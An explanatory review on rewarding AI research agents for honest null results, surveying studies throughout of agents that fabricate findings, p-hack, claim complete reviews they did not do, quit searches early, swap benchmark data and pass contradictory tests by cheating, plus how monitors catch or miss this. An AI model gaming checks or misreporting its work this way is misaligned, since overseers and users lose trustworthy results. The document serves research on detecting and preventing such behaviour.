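# Rewarding AI research agents for honest null results without rewarding early quitting

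## Why it is hard to pay for a search that finds nothing

AI research agents are large language models that carry out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and report what they found. People use them to look for faults in software, check whether a dataset supports a hypothesis and try out new methods in machine learning. Often there is nothing to find, and the right outcome is a null result, which is a report that a search or test found no effect, answer or object of the kind sought.

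Null results tell other researchers where not to look, and a research record without them contains only successes. Developers shape an agent's behaviour largely through rewards. If only discoveries earn reward, training pushes the agent towards cherry-picking results or inventing them. If "nothing found" earns reward too, the agent can collect it without looking. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which an agent's action takes effort or resources and others observe it only imperfectly.

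### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer or report, not on how the agent reached it. The grader may compare a mathematics answer with a known one, for example, or run tests on code. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes outcome rewards as the typical way to train agents on tasks of many turns, but points out that they give every step the same credit, whether it helped or not.

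Much current training uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a reward counts only by comparison. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a plain account of it. The model attempts one task several times, and these attempts form a rollout group. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the attempt's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success pays 1 and failure 0, the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen with 44% of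 groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates.

Consider a task with nothing to find and a grader that rewards only discoveries. Eight honest attempts all score zero, so the group has no effect on training. If one of the eight instead reports an invented discovery and the grader accepts it, that attempt gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, while the seven honest ones get −0.38 each. The model can then learn nothing from that task except to invent discoveries.

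### The same report with and without the work

An honest null is a null result that the agent reports after doing the work the result implies. Early quitting means reporting a null without completing a reasonable search. Both can produce the same report, such as "I reviewed the files and found no defects", and a grader that sees only the report has to give them the same score.

A null result from an honest search is much more useful to a reader than one from an agent that quit early. Suppose that one search in ten has something to find, and that an agent that does the work finds it four times in five. An honest null then lowers the chance that something is there from 10% to about 2%, while a null from an agent that quit at once leaves it at 10%. If half of the agents quit at once and the reader cannot tell which, a null lowers the chance only to about 6%, so the quitters also make the honest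 reports less useful.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' reports differ from the work they did. In 1,140 runs, the researchers asked twelve models to review collections of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service or to vet a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the models' context windows, and the agents were asked to say how they had scoped the review. The researchers used the record of tool calls to calculate coverage, the share of the assigned search that the agent carried out. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

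Even by that lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, since Smyth and colleagues chose large and demanding collections after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

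The figure is lower in ordinary work, but still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37.24% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what those records established. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who credits a stated success without examining the records is rewarding the report rather than the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce unfaithful reporting.

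A null result can also be weak even when every statement in it is true, partly because the same verdict covers two different situations. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts had to declare a hypothesis supported or not supported, and "not supported" included both evidence against the hypothesis and too little evidence to decide. An agent can always get the second kind of "not supported" result by stopping early.

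In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. One agent had to design a detector for shifts in tabular data. It rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, leaving 59% of its budget unspent. A reviewer who had co-written the original paper called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

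In five cases a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught each one before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or distorted experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. Some of their collaborators still argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward's designers intended. The experiment is small, and its design may have contributed to the early settling, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain.

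### Fabricated positives

The opposite failure is a fabricated positive, a reported finding that the agent's own work does not support. Some of these findings are made up. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its research tasks when verification confirmed none.

Some false findings come from selective reporting. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives a statistically significant result. At the usual threshold, a test of an effect that does not exist comes out significant one time in twenty, so twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The real figure is lower for analyses of a single dataset, because they overlap. Every number in the resulting report can be genuine, but the report leaves out the other nineteen tests.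 *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that the reader of the final paper cannot tell such a result from a real one.

Agents make this form of fabrication easier. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) argues that fast, inexpensive analysis makes it easier to search many specifications for one that supports a preferred claim. It is easy to accidentally create an incentive for this. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) recalls a standard result from economics that rewarding a visible proxy for a hard-to-observe quality shifts effort to the proxy. Reported discoveries and reported nulls are both proxies of this kind.

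### A small incentive model

The simplified algebraic model below shows how much the two failures constrain each other. It is meant for comparing the cases in later sections and does not come from any of the works cited.

Suppose an agent takes on a search in which there is something to find with probability π. If there is, real work finds it with probability d. The work has cost c. The developer gives a reward of R1 for an accepted discovery and R0 for a null report. A check catches a fabricated discovery with probability q, in which case the agent receives a penalty F instead of R1. Genuine discoveries always pass the check.

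An agent that works and reports honestly can expect πd·R1 + (1 − πd)·R0 − c. An agent that quits at once and reports a null receives R0. Working is at least as good as quitting when

πd(R1 − R0) ≥ c.

Now take an agent that has done the work and found nothing. The cost is gone either way. An honest null pays R0, while a fabricated positive pays R1 with probability 1 − q and loses F with probability q. Honesty is at least as good as fabrication when

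R1 − R0 ≤ q(R1 + F).

The gap between the two payments must therefore be wide enough to make searching worthwhile and narrow enough that an agent with nothing to show does not gain by inventing something. Both can hold only if

R1 + F ≥ c / (πdq).

With the odds from the earlier example, π = 0.1 and d = 0.8, and a cost c of 1, the gap R1 − R0 must be at least 12.5. Suppose the reward for a discovery, R1, is 15 and there is no penalty for fabrication. If the check catches half of all fabrications (q = 0.5), the gap can be at most 7.5 to keep the agent honest, so no value of R0 works. If it catches nine in ten, the gap can be as large as 13.5, and any R0 between 1.5 and 2.5 satisfies both conditions. A penalty can make up for weak detection. At q = 0.5, a penalty of 10 is just enough, with R0 at 2.5. The required gap grows in proportion as discoveries become rarer, reaching 125 if only one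 search in a hundred has something to find.

So far every null earns the same. Suppose the developer adds a check on effort, which catches a null made without work with probability a. The agent then loses R0 and pays a penalty F0. This is a simple effort-conditioned reward, a reward for a null that depends on evidence of how much work preceded it. The evidence might come from the agent's transcript, or from targets that the developer has secretly hidden in the search space, a device that later sections take up. A quitter's null is now worth only R0 − a(R0 + F0), and working is at least as good as quitting when

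πd(R1 − R0) + a(R0 + F0) ≥ c.

The gap between R1 and R0 no longer has to supply the whole incentive to search. But the check makes a further condition necessary. Without it, working paid at least R0, and R0 was at least as much as fabrication paid, so working could not lose to fabrication. Once quitting pays less than R0, that argument fails. An agent might prefer an honest null after a real search and still do better by skipping the search and inventing a discovery at the start. The developer must also make sure that

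πd·R1 + (1 − πd)·R0 − c ≥ (1 − q)·R1 − qF.

The table gives the expected payments for R1 = 5, R0 = 3, F = 1, F0 = 2, q = 0.5 and a = 0.2, with π, d and c as before.

| What the agent does | Expected payment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Works and reports honestly | πd·R1 + (1 − πd)·R0 − c | 2.16 |
| Quits and reports a null | R0 − a(R0 + F0) | 2.00 |
| Fabricates without working | (1 − q)·R1 − qF | 2.00 |
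| Works, then fabricates if nothing turns up | πd·R1 + (1 − πd)·[(1 − q)·R1 − qF] − c | 1.24 |

Honest work beats quitting even when the effort check catches only one quitter in five. R1 + F is 6 here, whereas without an effort check it must be at least 25 at the same q of 0.5.

The margin is small, however. If q drops to 0.45, fabricating a result without doing the work earns 2.30 and becomes the best choice, even though an agent that had already searched would still prefer the 3 it earns by reporting honestly. Working also stops being the best choice if the effort check wrongly flags one honest null in twenty, because its expected reward falls to 1.93, less than either kind of cheating earns.

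### Where the model departs from training

In this model, the agent is a contractor who weighs pay against effort. But effort doesn't reduce a language model's reward in training unless the developer subtracts a penalty for it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied stopped with money and time left. Training mostly favours the behaviour that is easiest to learn, which depends on what the language model already does often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

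*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from agents that answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in. In one street photo, a woman holds up a device too small to recognise without zooming. People in that pose usually hold a smartphone, so on most such photos guessing without zooming earns the same reward as looking, and training on the final answer cannot correct the guessing. When the researchers edited the photo to show a TV remote, an agent called DeepEyes zoomed in on the remote but still wrote that the image confirmed a smartphone. It answered correctly when given only the zoomed image in a new conversation. A check that counted zooms would have passed this agent, so the probability a in the model has to refer to work the agent used in its report, which is harder to verify than work it merely performed.

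Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may also fail to separate work from claims if the tasks are too easy. If a model always did the work it reported during training, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks that take much longer to do but are just as easy to claim to have done. They did not test this explanation.

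The amounts in the model do not carry over directly either. In the model, the natural remedy is to raise R1 or the penalties until honest work earns the most. But Lin and colleagues prove that under GRPO, multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every advantage unchanged. If some attempts in a group report an accepted discovery and the rest report a null, rewards of 15 and 2 therefore train the agent exactly as 1 and 0 would. Likewise, if an effort check catches one attempt in a group of twelve and the other eleven all receive R0, the caught attempt's advantage is −3.32 whether the penalty is 2 or 200. The developer can still change how often the checks catch something, and the relative size of the rewards in groups where three or more different rewards occur.

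Very small changes to the reward cause a separate problem. Lin and colleagues consider twelve correct attempts, one of which loses a tiny amount of reward for an extra zoom. Although correct, that attempt gets −3.32, a heavier penalty than the −1 for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right. A developer who deducts a little reward for effort, to save computing time, may therefore teach the agent to quit.

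A bonus can do similar damage. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed the task, most of the difference in their rewards came from this bonus, and dividing by σ magnified it to the size of a normal reward difference. The three runs, with bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, all collapsed, with final success rates of 1% or less. Without the division by σ, agents given the bonus performed as well as those trained without it. A bonus for longer searches would operate under the same conditions whenever no attempt in a group finds anything.

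Some methods work around the normalisation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by σ. Lin and colleagues divide by a single number for the whole training batch, which preserves the ratios between rewards across different tasks.

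## AI scientists that choose which results to report

An AI scientist is a software system that carries out a research project from hypothesis to finished paper. It usually runs many experiments, scores them, and develops or writes up those that score highest. The score acts much like an outcome reward, except that it determines which results readers see without changing the language model's parameters.

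Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, peeking at test data, picking flattering metrics, and reporting only the experiments that did well on the test data.

### How the tests worked

The researchers needed a task that the language models could not have seen in training, so they invented one. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI scientist has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples, then report how accurate the program is on new ones. Because the researchers themselves wrote the rules and added the errors to the data, they knew what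 an honest result could look like.

In a test of benchmark choice, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four of 20 datasets, which were listed under random five-letter names. Each name came with a "best known" score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when the scores were hidden. When it could see them, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

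To detect peeking, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data in five of its 20 runs, using a smaller sample or data it had generated, and reported accuracies of up to 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the replacement, so a reader would have assumed the scores came from the real benchmark.

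To test whether the systems chose metrics that made their results look better, Luo and colleagues set a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered one more than the other. The systems' choices were arbitrary, but the researchers found no evidence that they selectively reported the higher score. When the instructions listed a certain measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures and sometimes substituted its own.

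### What the scoring step rewards

The clearest bias was in the step that picks the winning experiment. Machine-learning researchers normally use training data to fit a method, validation data to choose between methods, and test data once, at the end, to measure the winner. If they also use the test data to pick the winner, the final score is too high. Suppose five methods all guess at random on a test set of 1,000 examples. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of the five will score about 51.8% on average.

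Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates in each set ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Each system's own scoring step picked a winner. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left the rest unchanged, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. The table shows how often each system picked the candidates at the two ends of the ranking, in 200 trials per condition.

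| System and test scores | Picked the best on training and validation | Picked the worst on training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

This bias can occur without intent to mislead. Both systems let the scoring step see the test results, and withholding them would remove this source of bias. The reversed candidates are artificial, whereas in ordinary runs a method that does well on validation data usually does well on test data too, so the bias probably inflates real results less than the table might suggest.

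### Coding agents and the minimum wage

Those two systems have a selection step built into their software. A coding agent that analyses data has no such step, but it still has to decide which of its analyses to report. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, studied that decision by giving agents the data from a well-known economics paper by David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase and compared the changes in employment.

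The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna to explore several defensible analyses, lead with the "most statistically compelling finding", keep a full record and report limitations honestly. The agent concluded that the minimum wage increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Card and Krueger's estimate was similar, at 2.30 workers with a p-value of 0.055.

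An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its earlier work. Gunsilius and colleagues drew 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants and let a fresh copy of the agent analyse each one. They also ran the original analysis on every sample, to see how significant it would have looked there. This allowed them to correct the p-value:

corrected p = p × λ

Here λ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is p or lower, divided by the overall probability that it chooses the analysis. If there is no effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of 0.025 or lower in 2.5% of datasets. If the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis in those datasets as it is overall (λ = 2), the p-value will be that low in 5% of the datasets where it chooses the analysis, so it should report a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.025.

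GPT-6-Luna repeated its original analysis in 12.6% of the samples where that analysis reached a p-value of 0.025 or lower, and in 7.2% of the others. This gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Its upper confidence bound, which allows for the limited number of reruns, is 0.052, so the finding no longer passes the researchers' test at the 5% level.

The fresh copies reported p-values that bunched just below 0.05. Most of this bunching came from how they measured employment and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain. To measure employment, agents could count all workers or only full-time ones, convert part-time workers into full-time equivalents, and include or exclude managers. They chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. But full-time equivalents without managers seemed to be the default, and agents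 chose this measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result.

### The same model in different settings

Two stronger OpenAI models behaved much like GPT-6-Luna, with λ at 1.79 and 1.98. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, λ was 1.00, which means no measurable selection. Sonnet declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97.1% of its reruns. In one, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its reruns, so it might have been relying on prior knowledge of the paper. But when the researchers disguised the data, its λ rose only to 1.01.

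Sonnet was less careful in another task. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and asked the models for "one compelling, defensible finding". Sonnet led with a significant result in 74% of the datasets, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna. Sonnet may have recognised the openly worded request in the minimum wage task as an invitation to p-hack, but not the milder request here.

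The individual analyses were sound, but GPT-6-Luna chose among them after seeing the results, which produced the false findings. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran analyses that GPT-6-Luna had chosen on fresh data with no effect, and the results were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. Correcting for the choice of analysis reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per dataset. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test, with 240 reruns, found an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test specified in advance.

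*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* separates two ways results can influence an analysis. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short statement of belief, such as "immigration weakens support for the welfare state", and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. Agents with opposite beliefs started with nearly identical results. Their results moved apart over the rounds because they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and further apart when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the final analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled analyses.

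When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, the effect of beliefs appeared again with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna still selected for significance on the same data when a client asked for the most compelling finding. It was 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked at least as significant as it originally had. It selected for a strong result even when the client would not have welcomed it. The client was a group in favour of immigration, but in 13 of 20 runs on the full data the agent led with the same finding, that immigration goes with lower support for welfare.

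Agents can select null results in the same way. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same health survey. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and it did, with a p-value of 0.0006. They told the other to find no link, and it reported a p-value of 0.855. The demonstration was small, with one run per agent, but it suggests that an agent rewarded for null results could produce them by choosing its analysis, even after doing a lot of work.

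### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

In all these cases the reported numbers came from analyses that the agents had run, but agents also report work they did not do. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark built with scientists at US Department of Energy national laboratories, who each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own research. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

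In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that most of the errors were discrepancies between what a paper reported and what the agent had done, rather than outright invention. The integrity check's criterion for whether the paper matched the code failed in 52% of cases, and the one for whether numbers could be traced to their source failed in 38%. Criteria for open cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code, failed in 1% or less. Many of the discrepancies were modest. One paper claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, and another claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

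The researchers then checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of the 53, the number was in the files but the paper misdescribed it. One paper credited its new method with a score that the baseline had achieved, and another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though the agents may have calculated some of them while writing and never saved them. After adjusting for how they had sampled the claims, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misdescribed in this way.

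A misplaced number is still a fabricated positive if the paper's finding depends on it. But it may come from carelessness, and the labels do not record whether the errors made the results look better. The integrity check flagged selective reporting in only 5% of cases, which may be too low because selection leaves the reported numbers intact. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection.

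The figure of 114 also depends on the judge, which was OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. An OpenAI agent, astra-6, did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, while six of the nine agents had no papers pass. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-examine 30 of the papers, it passed 12 of them, compared with six for the original judge. Claude also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so their lead is probably not just due to a judge favouring its own company's models.

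### What execution logs add

A developer who wants to penalise fabricated positives has to detect them first. Luo and colleagues tested how much it helps a reviewer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, to see the system's logs and code as well as the paper. For each of the four faults, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code as well. Some faults were so rare that the researchers had to insert them by hand, and these may have been easier to spot than natural ones.

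For selective reporting, the reviewer caught 32% of the faulty projects when it read only the paper and 67% when it also had the logs and code. This share corresponds to q in the incentive model. With π, d and c as before, raising q from 0.32 to 0.67 lowers the smallest workable sum of reward and penalty, R1 + F, from about 39 to about 19. But the model assumes that genuine discoveries always pass. Even with the logs, this reviewer wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects, so a heavy penalty would often punish honest work.

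Searching the result files for a reported number is a weak check, because most wrong numbers also appear somewhere in those files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. They built a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the result files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also correct. A developer could reasonably reward certified numbers, but penalizing uncertified ones would mostly punish accurate reports.

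A log is not enough to correct for selection, because it contains only the analyses that the agent ran on the data it had. A proper correction also has to allow for the analyses it might have run on different data. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and corrected its own p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On other samples of the same restaurants it counted anywhere from 6 to 194, so the correction depended heavily on which sample it received. Gunsilius and colleagues estimated the corrected value at 0.053 by rerunning the agent. Their method can correct for selection, but it relies on agents to describe their own analyses truthfully, so it cannot correct for fabrication.

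Agents also tend to put their own warnings late in the report. In the simulated trials with no effect, all four models corrected many of their significant findings for the number of tests, and three corrected nearly all. But they gave the corrected p-value in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of those findings. A grader that reads only the headline would have rewarded nearly all of them as discoveries.

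### A society that gave null results equal credit

An experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, summarised in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), provides the strongest evidence that agents can report null results in large numbers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

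In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and other agents then cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Agents that audited headline findings against the saved files could reproduce every claim they tested.

Checks on code seem to have encouraged honesty as well. The agents founded a journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found a mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program had looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which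 was no longer significant. Referees that read only the text did worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those disclosed the limitation, which gives authors a reason to leave weaknesses out.

In the incentive model, equal credit makes R1 equal to R0, which removes the reason to invent discoveries but also the reason to search. The agents in this society ran experiments anyway, perhaps because they had no reason to avoid the effort. Weak hypotheses or short searches would also produce null results, so the low share of positive findings does not show that the searches were thorough. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. A ledger that ties each number to a file cannot catch this error, because the number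 is correct.

The society had no comparison group in which only positive results earned credit, so the effect of the rule is uncertain. The researchers also did not retrain the models on the credit they received. The other experiments did not change training either. Luo and colleagues changed the scores that a finished system saw, and Gunsilius and colleagues changed the data, the model and the request. Their results show that agents favour striking findings when a scoring step selects for them or a user asks for them. The idea that rewarding only discoveries in training would create the same habit is inferred from how such training works. Models could also have picked up the habit from published research, which favours significant results over null ones, as Fa and Culjak point out. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same research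 tasks and vary only the reward for a null report.

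## Coding agents given impossible tasks

In most research, nobody knows beforehand whether there is something to find, so a grader has trouble telling a correct null result from a wrong one. Researchers can avoid this problem by building tasks they know are impossible. The only honest outcome is then a report that the task is impossible, and any claimed success is fabricated. If they mix in solvable tasks, they can also measure how often the agent gives up on a task it could have done.

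Programming suits this approach because automatic tests usually decide whether code is acceptable. A test that demands the wrong behaviour makes honest success impossible.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to alter the tests for 103 hard programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software. In "one-off" versions, the model changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In "conflicting" versions, it added a copy of an existing test with a different expected answer, so that no normal program could pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the altered tests still passed with the known correct repair or with no repair at all.

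The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task description. OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, though only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and all eight models averaged 38%. Agents cheated more often when the original version of the task was easy, so they did not cheat only when a problem was too hard for them.

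Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the puzzles than on SWE-bench. It cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under a looser prompt and 1% under the strict one. A similar change to the prompt lowered its cheating rate on SWE-bench from 66% to 54%.

In these experiments, agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received a list of failed tests after each submission, so an agent that had correctly identified the problem had no way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so letting agents flag the task is not always enough.

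Researchers can also use the impossible tasks to measure q, the chance that a check catches a fabricated positive, because every pass on them is known to be fabricated. Language models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Some agents had given a plausible reason for the wrong behaviour, such as compatibility with older versions of the software, and these models accepted it.

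### Current models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They instructed agents to follow the specification, but also told them that a solution had to pass all the tests to be accepted. Each model made 120 attempts. The table shows how often each model cheated and what it told the user when it did.

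| Model | Attempts with cheating | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% | 82% |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the attempts where they cheated, so when they didn't report it, they had usually noticed it. Kimi K3 usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected. Its code was still wrong, but its report was much more useful than Gemini's. An outcome reward based on the tests would give both the same score.

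Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions, telling agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, and that such a report was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts that followed. They did not test the parts of the sentence separately, so the permission to report failure may have mattered less than the clearer rule.

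A warning that a human auditor would review every file change had a less consistent effect. It lowered cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% (57 of 60 attempts) to 43% (26 of 60) for Kimi K3, but made little or no difference to the other three models that cheated. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled the original five models, the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

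### Accepted shortcuts spread between agents

Whether an agent reports that a task is impossible also depends on what it sees other agents get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with puzzles from ImpossibleBench. Every agent could write "ABORT" and explain why the task was impossible. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked alone.

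Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' previous submissions. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so it marked honest code as a failure. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 runs when they received this sentence, while agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The 4% cheating rate among agents that saw only honest work is therefore not a stable baseline. In another experiment with the same model, 44% cheated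 when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% when it contained one.

Honest reports had less influence than accepted cheats. When Vaid added to the record an explanation from an agent that had aborted, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the explanation. A warning in the team chat worked better. When the record carried no labels, it reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Even seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

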